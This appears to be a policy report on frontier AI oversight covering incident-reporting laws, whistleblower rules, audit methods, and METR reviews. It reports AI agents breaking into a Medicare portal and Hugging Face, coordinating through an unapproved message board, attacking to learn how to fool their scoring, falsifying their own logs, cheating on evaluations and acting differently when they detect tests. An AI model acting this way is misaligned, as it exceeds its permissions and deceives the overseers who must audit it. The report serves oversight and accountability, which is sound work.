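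Public records laws don't cover incident reports in California, New York or Illinois. California may share the reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office can share them with "other governmental entities" and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The public will get anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

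The state laws have two other gaps. They require every frontier developer to report incidents but penalize only large ones for failing to do so, and they don't require anyone to tell the victim.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In June, OpenAI's agents entered a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's agents also entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined that attack during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Anthropic said that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

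| | Medicare statistics portal | Hugging Face | Three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| When it happened | 18 June | July | Summer |
| When the developer knew | Mid-August | By July, when it disclosed the breach | No date in Stanciuc |
| When the victim was told | 10 September | No date in Stanciuc | No date in Stanciuc |
| When authorities were told | 10 September; national cyber agency on 15 September | No date in Stanciuc; European Commission requested details in October | No date in Stanciuc; European Commission requested details in October |
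| Duty to report at the time | No clear duty | Arguable in California and the EU | Arguable in the EU |

The Medicare dates come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's account. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and testing and found the intrusion. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff read the email on 11 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, on 15 September. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier that month and said Altman had not mentioned the matter.

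The direct harm seems to have been small. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach, he said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reported that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. But the agent did open non-public files, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*.

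The email reached Australia 84 days after the intrusion. If OpenAI found the intrusion on about 15 August, roughly 58 of those days passed before the company knew, and the other 26 while it investigated. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it meant to finish investigating before it briefed the agencies, but concedes that it should have passed on its early findings. A 72-hour deadline running from 15 August would have expired on 18 August, the EU Code's five-day deadline on 20 August and California's 15-day deadline on 30 August. Any of these would have produced an earlier report if the incident had qualified, but none would have shortened the 58 days before OpenAI looked at its records. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to notice an intrusion sooner.

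The Medicare incident probably did not qualify as reportable anywhere. SB 53 was in force and applied to OpenAI, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The remaining criterion was deception of the developer, which is different from breaking into someone else's computer. Even a report to California might not have helped Australia, because the statute does not list foreign governments or agencies among those that may receive such reports. Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to notify, and here that organisation was the victim. Australia had no specific rule for AI developers, but the regulator it now plans would enforce one.

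The Hugging Face incident is a closer case under California law. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. If they concealed this from OpenAI, the deception category might apply. The exception for tests probably would not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. California would also have to prove that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute. The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, since any report would be exempt from disclosure. Whether California law required Anthropic to report its incidents would also depend on whether the model had deceived its developer.

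The EU Code fits all three incidents better because it explicitly lists cyberattacks, and both companies have signed it. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing. According to Stanciuc, the Commission was still asking the two companies for more detail in October, including whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

Services Australia's slow response also suggests that a reporting duty needs a proper recipient. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and 12 days passed between the email and the agency's first questions. A government that wants reports within 72 hours should have someone available to read them who has the technical knowledge to tell a serious report from a trivial one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how to sort incident information, and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents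 reaches government.

### Whistleblower protection

For about four weeks, some people at OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion but the Australian government did not. Whistleblower laws exist to protect employees who, in situations like this, tell an authority what their employer has kept to itself.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 apply to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A developer may not punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report but doesn't have to be right.

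These protections would have given little help to an OpenAI safety researcher who wanted to warn the Australian government in August. They do not cover disclosures to foreign governments, victims or journalists, and it would have been hard to present a minor breach of a statistics portal as a catastrophic danger.

Most engineers are not covered employees. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation, including a violation of SB 53, but it helps little when a dangerous practice is lawful. Illinois protects more people. Its AI law has nearly the same rules for covered employees, but also lets them report to the state's emergency management agency. Its general Whistleblower Act, which the legislature amended at the same time, also protects any employee who tells a government agency in good faith about a substantial and specific danger to public health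 or safety, even if the employer has broken no law.

Illinois and California both require large frontier developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and tell its officers and directors about the reports every quarter, leaving out any whom a report accuses. California's SB 53 has the same requirement as the Illinois law in almost the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an improvement on California's approach. Anonymity may not protect employees much in practice, because if four people worked on a test, a manager who reads a complaint about it can probably guess who wrote it.

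Retaliation is therefore likely to end up in court, where California's AI law protects employees better than Illinois's does. In California, an employee only has to show that whistleblowing probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order a temporary halt to the retaliation, which stays in force during an appeal, and can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. Illinois's AI law lacks these provisions and creates no private right to sue, so an employee there would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The Illinois law also seems to contain a drafting error. Its exemption of employee reports from public disclosure refers to section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and someone may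 eventually ask a court to release a report on that basis.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. The state's general labour law protects employees who report violations or serious dangers to public health or safety, but the Act does not require developers to provide an anonymous channel or to explain these rights to staff. In the EU, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter said in 2025 that existing protections had gaps and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. The Office opened one that November.

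### Near misses and the limits of immunity

Albanese called the Medicare breach "minor in terms of direct implications" but warned that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Aviation regulators have long collected reports of events like this, which did little harm but could have done much more.

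The US system for reporting aviation incidents grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting such events in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

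A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a report. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, add the report to a public database and send warnings about hazards. The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the person reported within ten days, did not act deliberately and had no violation on record from the previous five years.

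A rough calculation shows why the waiver matters. Suppose Larkfield discovers that a model hid from its monitoring for an hour and did no damage. The law requires a report, and an honest one would reveal that the company had skipped a step in its own safety framework. Call the penalty for that breach F. If Larkfield stays silent, the state finds out with probability p and adds a penalty C for concealment. Looking only at expected fines, Larkfield gains from reporting when:

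F < p × (F + C)

If the fine F is $1 million and the chance of detection p is 5%, the added penalty C for failing to report would have to exceed $19 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, so Larkfield would pay $100,000 on average if it stayed silent and $1 million if it reported. If the state waived F for companies that report promptly, Larkfield would pay no fine for reporting, while staying silent would still cost it $100,000 on average. Real companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, and some would report because they ought to, but a regulator that imposes the full fine on every company that reports itself should expect fewer reports.

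None of the state laws offers this kind of waiver. An incident is not itself a violation, but a report can expose one. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the Attorney General, who can sue. The EU Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to European data-breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but says the principle may not hold in practice.

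Immunity for AI developers would need tighter limits than immunity for pilots, because a pilot who repeats a dangerous mistake may die, while most of the harm from a developer's mistake falls on other people. With full immunity, a company could keep reporting the same failure without fixing it, or report a deliberate breach just before an auditor found it. A sensible rule would probably waive or reduce penalties for unintended events that did little harm and were reported promptly, but not if the company had concealed something or failed to fix a known problem. The regulator should also remain free to use evidence it obtains independently, such as the company's logs. Otherwise, companies could shield any fact from enforcement by reporting it.

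Anonymity would also be harder to provide. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies build frontier models, and a description of an unusual incident would often identify the company. A confidential system for AI would therefore have to share most of its lessons privately among developers and governments, and publish less than NASA does. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute could plausibly run one, since they understand the technology and cannot fine anyone. But they need developers' permission to test models, so they might be slow to press a company that reported the same problem twice.

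## How an audit checks a developer's claims

Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports all come from the developer, so someone else has to check them. An auditor can check a specific claim more easily than whether a company is "safe". Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, states in its safety framework that "no model is released before its dangerous-capability tests are complete". To check this, an auditor has to settle what the sentence means, find every case it covers, and compare the staff's written records with the company's computer logs.

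### Auditing one claim

The auditor first defines the terms of the claim, because several have more than one reasonable meaning. "Released" could mean only public sale, or it could include a preview for one customer or use by Larkfield's own engineers. "Complete" could mean that the last test had finished, or that a manager had read and approved the results. "Model" may or may not include a small update. The auditor writes the definitions down before seeing any results, so that neither side can later pick the reading that suits it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of advance commitment, which scientists call pre-registration. It is the most detailed account so far of how audits of frontier developers could work.

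Next, the auditor asks Larkfield for a complete list of the past year's releases and checks it against records that other teams keep, such as server logs, access permissions and customer invoices. The auditor picks models from those records and looks for each one on the list. If a model answered two million requests in March but is not on the list, the auditor has a serious finding before reviewing any test files.

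The auditor then draws releases from the list at random. For each one, they compare the approval form, the test log and the server log that shows when somebody first used the model. Staff can fill in a form after the event, but backdating records consistently in three separate systems is harder. The auditor also has to confirm that Larkfield tested the version it released. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this with statistical signatures, which involves comparing patterns in the outputs of two models.

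Interviews help the auditor understand the records. The auditor speaks to engineers separately, preferably before they have seen the company's written answers, and asks what happens when a test is running late and a launch is due. An engineer might say that managers approve releases on Friday, before the testers finish on Monday. The auditor would then check the logs for tests that finished after the release was approved, especially over weekends.

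Next, the auditor reruns a few of the tests on the same model versions. If the new scores are close to the logged ones, Larkfield probably ran the tests as it described. The rerun does not show whether the tests were good, and Larkfield's earlier cybersecurity test, which allowed twenty minutes per network, would have passed this check easily.

Larkfield then sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors. For example, it might point out that the auditor misread a time zone and that a test recorded as a breach had finished an hour before release. But it should not be able to negotiate the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record the company's objections and, where appropriate, publish them with the response. The final report gives the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the assurance level, and the conclusions and the reasoning for them. If Larkfield refused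 to hand over some records without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose Larkfield made 2,000 release decisions during the year, counting every new version, customer variant and internal tool. The auditor examines 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 clean decisions is about:

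(1 − p)^300

To find the 95% upper bound, the auditor looks for the breach rate at which a clean sample would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore just under 1%. Statisticians approximate it with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the sample size and here gives 3/300, or 1%. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) A clean sample of 30 would give a bound of about 10%, and a clean sample of 3,000, at a company with far more releases, would give about 0.1%.

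A bound of 1% still allows up to 20 breaches among 2,000 decisions, and one of those could involve Larkfield's most dangerous model. The calculation weights a chatbot's spelling update and a new frontier model equally. An auditor should therefore check every release of the most capable models and sample only the rest. At a company with forty releases a year, the auditor should check them all.

The calculation also assumes that every decision was equally likely to be selected. Suppose Larkfield broke its rule in 100 of the 2,000 cases, or 5%. A random sample of 300 would contain 15 breaches on average, and the chance of missing all of them would be less than one in a million. But if Larkfield chooses the 300 files, it can pick only from the 1,900 cases without a breach, and the auditor will find none.

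A random sample would fail in the same way if Larkfield left the 100 breaches off the list. The auditor would report an upper bound of 1% when the true rate was 5%. A larger sample would not help, because the auditor could read all 1,900 listed files without finding a breach. The auditor could discover the omission only by comparing the list with other records.

### Five kinds of examination

The audit of Larkfield's claim is mostly a compliance review, which compares a company's conduct with a rule or promise. People also use "audit" for several other kinds of work meant to answer different questions.

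| Examination | What the auditor does | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Compares records with a rule | Whether the company followed the rule in the cases examined | Whether the rule makes anyone safer |
| Review of internal controls | Checks who can approve, block or override a decision | Whether the company's procedures would probably prevent or catch a breach | Whether managers will bypass the procedures next time |
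| Model evaluation | Gives a model tasks and measures its performance | That the model has a dangerous ability, if it displays one | That the model lacks an ability it did not display |
| Security test | Tries to break in, as an attacker would | That a weakness exists, if the testers find one | That no weakness exists |
| Account of compute use | Compares the company's total computing with its recorded jobs | Whether there was room for a large undisclosed training run | What the resulting model can do |

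A compliance review checks whether a developer has followed the rules, while a review of internal controls also gives some evidence about whether it will follow them in the future. If Larkfield's release software blocks a model's release until the testing system sends a finished result, somebody would have to override the software deliberately to release the model early. If the only safeguard is an email from a busy manager, a year without breaches may be largely due to luck.

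Model evaluations and security tests give much stronger evidence when they find a problem than when they don't. A testing team that steals Larkfield's model weights proves that theft is possible, but a failed attempt shows only that the team could not do it in the time available. Evaluations are also harder to interpret because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

An account of compute use works more like bookkeeping. Suppose Larkfield has 50,000 chips running day and night for 90 days, which makes 108 million chip-hours. Its recorded jobs add up to 100 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the missing 8 million chip-hours could have supplied:

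8,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold, but only about an eighth of the threshold in the American state laws. The gap may have an ordinary explanation, such as broken chips or badly labelled experiments, and the auditor would ask for one. The method is better at ruling out huge training runs than small ones. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards takes comparatively little computing, so the auditor could easily miss it when the figures are rounded.

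Brundage and colleagues think compute accounting is technically difficult. They expect that auditors will mostly have to trust companies' figures in less demanding audits.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send requests to a model and read its outputs, much as a customer does. This is enough to show that a model can write a working cyberattack. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had only this kind of access in December 2025. The auditor can learn much more if the company also supplies a version without safety filters, which helps show what the model might do if the filters failed or a thief removed them.

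Grey-box access also gives an auditor some internal information, such as training details or logs of the company's own tests. The auditor can then check how the company arrived at a score and may discover, for example, that it ran a test five times and published the best result.

White-box access includes the model's weights and inner workings. The auditor can train the model further to draw out abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal, or study its internal activity for signs that it is deliberately performing badly. Either method makes a finding that the model lacks an ability more credible, but does not prove it.

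An auditor with complete access to a model could still know very little about the company that built it. For example, access to the model would not settle Larkfield's claim about when it ran its tests, because the weights do not record this. The auditor needs logs, approval records and conversations with staff.

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, since model weights and training methods are worth a great deal to rivals and foreign governments. To reduce this risk, an auditor can work at the company's offices or on a laptop that the company monitors. Engineers are also developing secure computing systems that let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, OpenMined's PySyft, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

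### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much access and effort went into a finding. The table includes red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
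|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with their reasoning and with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; compute records; decision records; staff from several departments | Reruns of some company tests; extensive red-teaming; checks that the tested and released models match | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
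| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen; study of models' inner workings | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; full access to the organisation; inspection of computing sites at short notice | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; physical tests of chips; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

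The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company is not actively deceptive and that the areas sampled are typical. AAL-3 should catch most attempts at concealment. AAL-4 is meant to withstand determined, well-funded cheating, and Brundage and colleagues think it could one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

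On this scale, Larkfield's claim needs at least an AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues say an audit at that level could conclude, for example, that a company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. But Larkfield's claim covers every model, and undisclosed systems are among the things they say an AAL-2 audit cannot detect. An AAL-2 auditor could say that the sampled releases complied, but would need something closer to AAL-3 to rule out omissions from the list.

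Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on computing, so a shortage of qualified auditors and companies' reluctance to share secrets are probably bigger obstacles than the price.

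The scale is mostly a proposal so far. Its dates for the upper levels depended on large investments starting soon, and some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR. It is still useful because a regulator can ask which level an audit reached, and an auditor who spent three weeks with a chatbot could not honestly claim AAL-3.

### Abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. They describe four forms. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates how several could arise.

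"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible model and missing a riskier one. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An auditor who had looked only at OpenAI's public products in June could have found them well controlled and never learned that this model existed.

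"Configuration drift" occurs when a company changes the filters, tools or instructions around a model, so that an earlier finding no longer applies. The other 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose cybersecurity filters OpenAI had switched off for the test. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Auditors testing the public version would therefore have learned little about the version used in the attack, even though the underlying model was the same. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically after a significant change.

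Safe components can also form an unsafe system. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, but let them install software from a shared repository. The agents discovered that they could create folders there that other agents could read, and they used these folders as an unapproved message board. Someone who tested a single agent and separately checked that the repository delivered software correctly might have found nothing wrong with either.

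The fourth error concerns security. A company may protect its public service with passwords and usage limits but store its model weights on a poorly defended network. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor praised. Brundage and colleagues say that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and that other thefts have probably not been made public.

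One proposal is to audit the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. This is sensible but expensive, and there is no standard method for combining the results into one judgement. Narrower audits are still useful for specific questions. A hospital that wants to know whether a product leaks patients' data does not need an inspection of every data centre, as long as the auditor states clearly what the audit left out.

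### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

Sabotage risk is the danger that an AI model, acting on its own, will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, it might hide a weakness in a company's code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged this risk to be very low, though not zero, for the company's deployed models. Anthropic asked METR to review the report's argument.

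The work took about ten weeks, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft, an internal review and samples of test data. METR sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm, including one about the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Testers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if a developer rewards or punishes it during training, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning no matter what it is going to do.

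Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that the first answer was dishonest, but the company might not have found its mistake without METR's question.

METR had much less success with interviews. It wanted to question employees who had not seen Anthropic's written answers, but managed to interview only one, who broadly confirmed them. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into its models. METR still agreed that the risk was low. Brundage and colleagues later counted this review among the first AAL-1 audits, which seems about right given how heavily it depended on Anthropic's own account.

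A second review, of the model Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 11 February to 4 March 2026. The reviewers read five passages that the public could not see and sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). They again agreed with the company's main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought some of the evidence was weak.

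One of METR's criticisms concerned a staff survey, which was Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not do the work of a junior researcher. In its report, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for one within three months, even with better tools. In its technical document for the model, the company disclosed that three participants had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR could not tell whether the follow-up had cleared up a misunderstanding or put pressure on them. Like Larkfield's test score, the published figure was accurate but gave readers too much confidence. METR classed the wording as a minor issue. It objected more strongly to Anthropic's reliance on such a small survey, which it did not expect to catch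 worrying new abilities reliably.

METR also had its own evidence from measuring how long a task each model could handle. It caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not used identical methods for the two. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly over the company's tests of the model's intentions, which METR thought might have missed other bad behaviour, partly because the model may have recognised some of them as tests. METR also thought there was limited evidence on how well the model could hide its reasoning, because Anthropic had not used further training to find out.

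METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but an auditor who has to decide before release would not have it.

The correction stage worked well. Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published both versions of its review, so readers can see which criticisms the company answered. The terms of the review were less satisfactory. Anthropic could redact confidential information and veto publication. It did not use the veto, and METR says it wants future agreements to exclude one.

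METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research. METR again objected to the use of a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. The conclusion could still be correct, but readers would need other reasons to believe it. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that when Anthropic published its next risk report in August, its Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review but had not done so.

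### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August 2026. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The three researchers also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

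The original plan was for two days and about 285 records. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could not show how typical the behaviour was. METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back. On the third visit, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 records, selected with a simple search for every agent that used the main message board.

The team then checked these records for gaps. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its records produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor would test Larkfield's list of releases in much the same way, by starting from a separate record and checking whether the company's files account for it. The team's check had a weakness, because OpenAI supplied both sets of data and the team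 could not search the company's systems directly.

The findings showed that about 700 agents carried out the attack, while earlier reports had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The team also worked out a likely motive. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, and the creators of the exercises estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring system, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked.

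Agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions, which is a problem for anyone who plans to audit AI companies by reading logs. About 7% of the records contained at least one false entry. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the log showed "SPOOFTEST". All the false entries found were small and obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor of agents therefore needs at least some logs that the agents cannot access.

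Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, read most of them. OpenAI provided the computing for free, worth roughly $400,000. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The team found no evidence that it had lied to them but was not confident that they would have noticed a lie. Checking the results with another company's model would have been a sensible precaution, but people would still have needed to read more of the records themselves.

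OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

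The investigation was therefore narrower than an audit. It established a good deal about one week in July, but it did not test whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework or the law. OpenAI could also redact any confidential information from the published text, although METR could say whether important material was missing. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry about this because it would not need an invitation.

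## How far tests of the models can be trusted

An auditor who has confirmed that a developer ran a test as described still has to work out what the result shows. A model fails a safety test if it displays a dangerous ability or does something forbidden, and otherwise passes. A pass can be misleading because the test measured the wrong thing, the testers drew out too little of the model's ability, or the model detected the test and acted differently. A badly built test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

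### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect two kinds of validity. Construct validity means a test measures the ability it is named after, and ecological validity means the test conditions resemble those in which people will use the model.

Many cybersecurity tests hide a string of text inside a simulated network and count a break-in as successful if the model reports the string. A model that finds the string in a carelessly stored scoring file gets full marks without breaking into anything. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A regulator who saw only the scores could overestimate a model's hacking skill and miss its tendency to cheat.

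The transcript, a record of each step the model took, often shows which of these happened, but only to a careful reader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, published in November, peralice (2026) described skimming runs by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations sounded so honest that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it claimed to have used.

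### Tests that draw out too little

Larkfield's twenty-minute network test is an extreme example, but real testers also limit the computing an agent may use, mostly to save money. UK AISI found that raising these limits changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how fast the field seems to be improving.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a certain network each time it tries, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

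1 − 0.98^n

If each attempt at an attack has a 2% chance of working, a test of five attempts will find nothing about nine times out of ten, while 200 attempts have about a 98% chance of at least one success. A criminal gang can make 200 attempts, so testers who want to rule out an attack need at least as much time and computing power as the attacker would have, and equally good tools.

### Models that detect a test

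Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Hiding a test from a model can be hard. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

A regulator needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, because recognition does no harm if the behaviour stays the same. peralice measured this by taking a task on which models tend to cheat and adding one sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the design is good because only the sentence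 changed.

Developers more often report how frequently a model noticed a test than how noticing changed its behaviour. Anthropic reviewed its own safety audits of Mythos 5.2 using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested seemed to have shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

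Suppose, as a made-up example, that Larkfield's model misbehaves in one of 100 test runs, and that awareness of the test shaped its choices in 43 of the others. If, without that awareness, the model would have misbehaved in those 43 runs at the same rate as in the remaining 57, its true rate of misbehaviour is about 1.8%. If it would have misbehaved in all 43, the true rate is 44%. The regulator can narrow this range only by asking for paired runs, with and without the signs of a test.

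### Transluce's study of who is asking

A model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can include the email address of the user's account in the text the model reads, so an auditor using it might reveal their employer. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this effect with Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory.

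The study used user profiles for 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented ordinary Americans. Each identity gave Claude the same four kinds of task, with about 100 items per task. Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard exam questions, graded an assistant's answers, and responded to possibly harmful requests. The user's identity should not have affected its responses in any of these tasks.

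| Measure | Average shift for well-known AI figures, compared with ordinary users |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it had said | 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Grade for an answer, out of 10 | 0.11 points lower |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence | 4.0 percentage points higher |
| Outright refusal of borderline requests | About the same |

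The shifts in the first four rows are small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The invented employees of the same organisations produced weaker shifts in the same direction, so an employer's name also has some effect. A few individuals had much larger effects. For one Anthropic researcher, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 percentage points.

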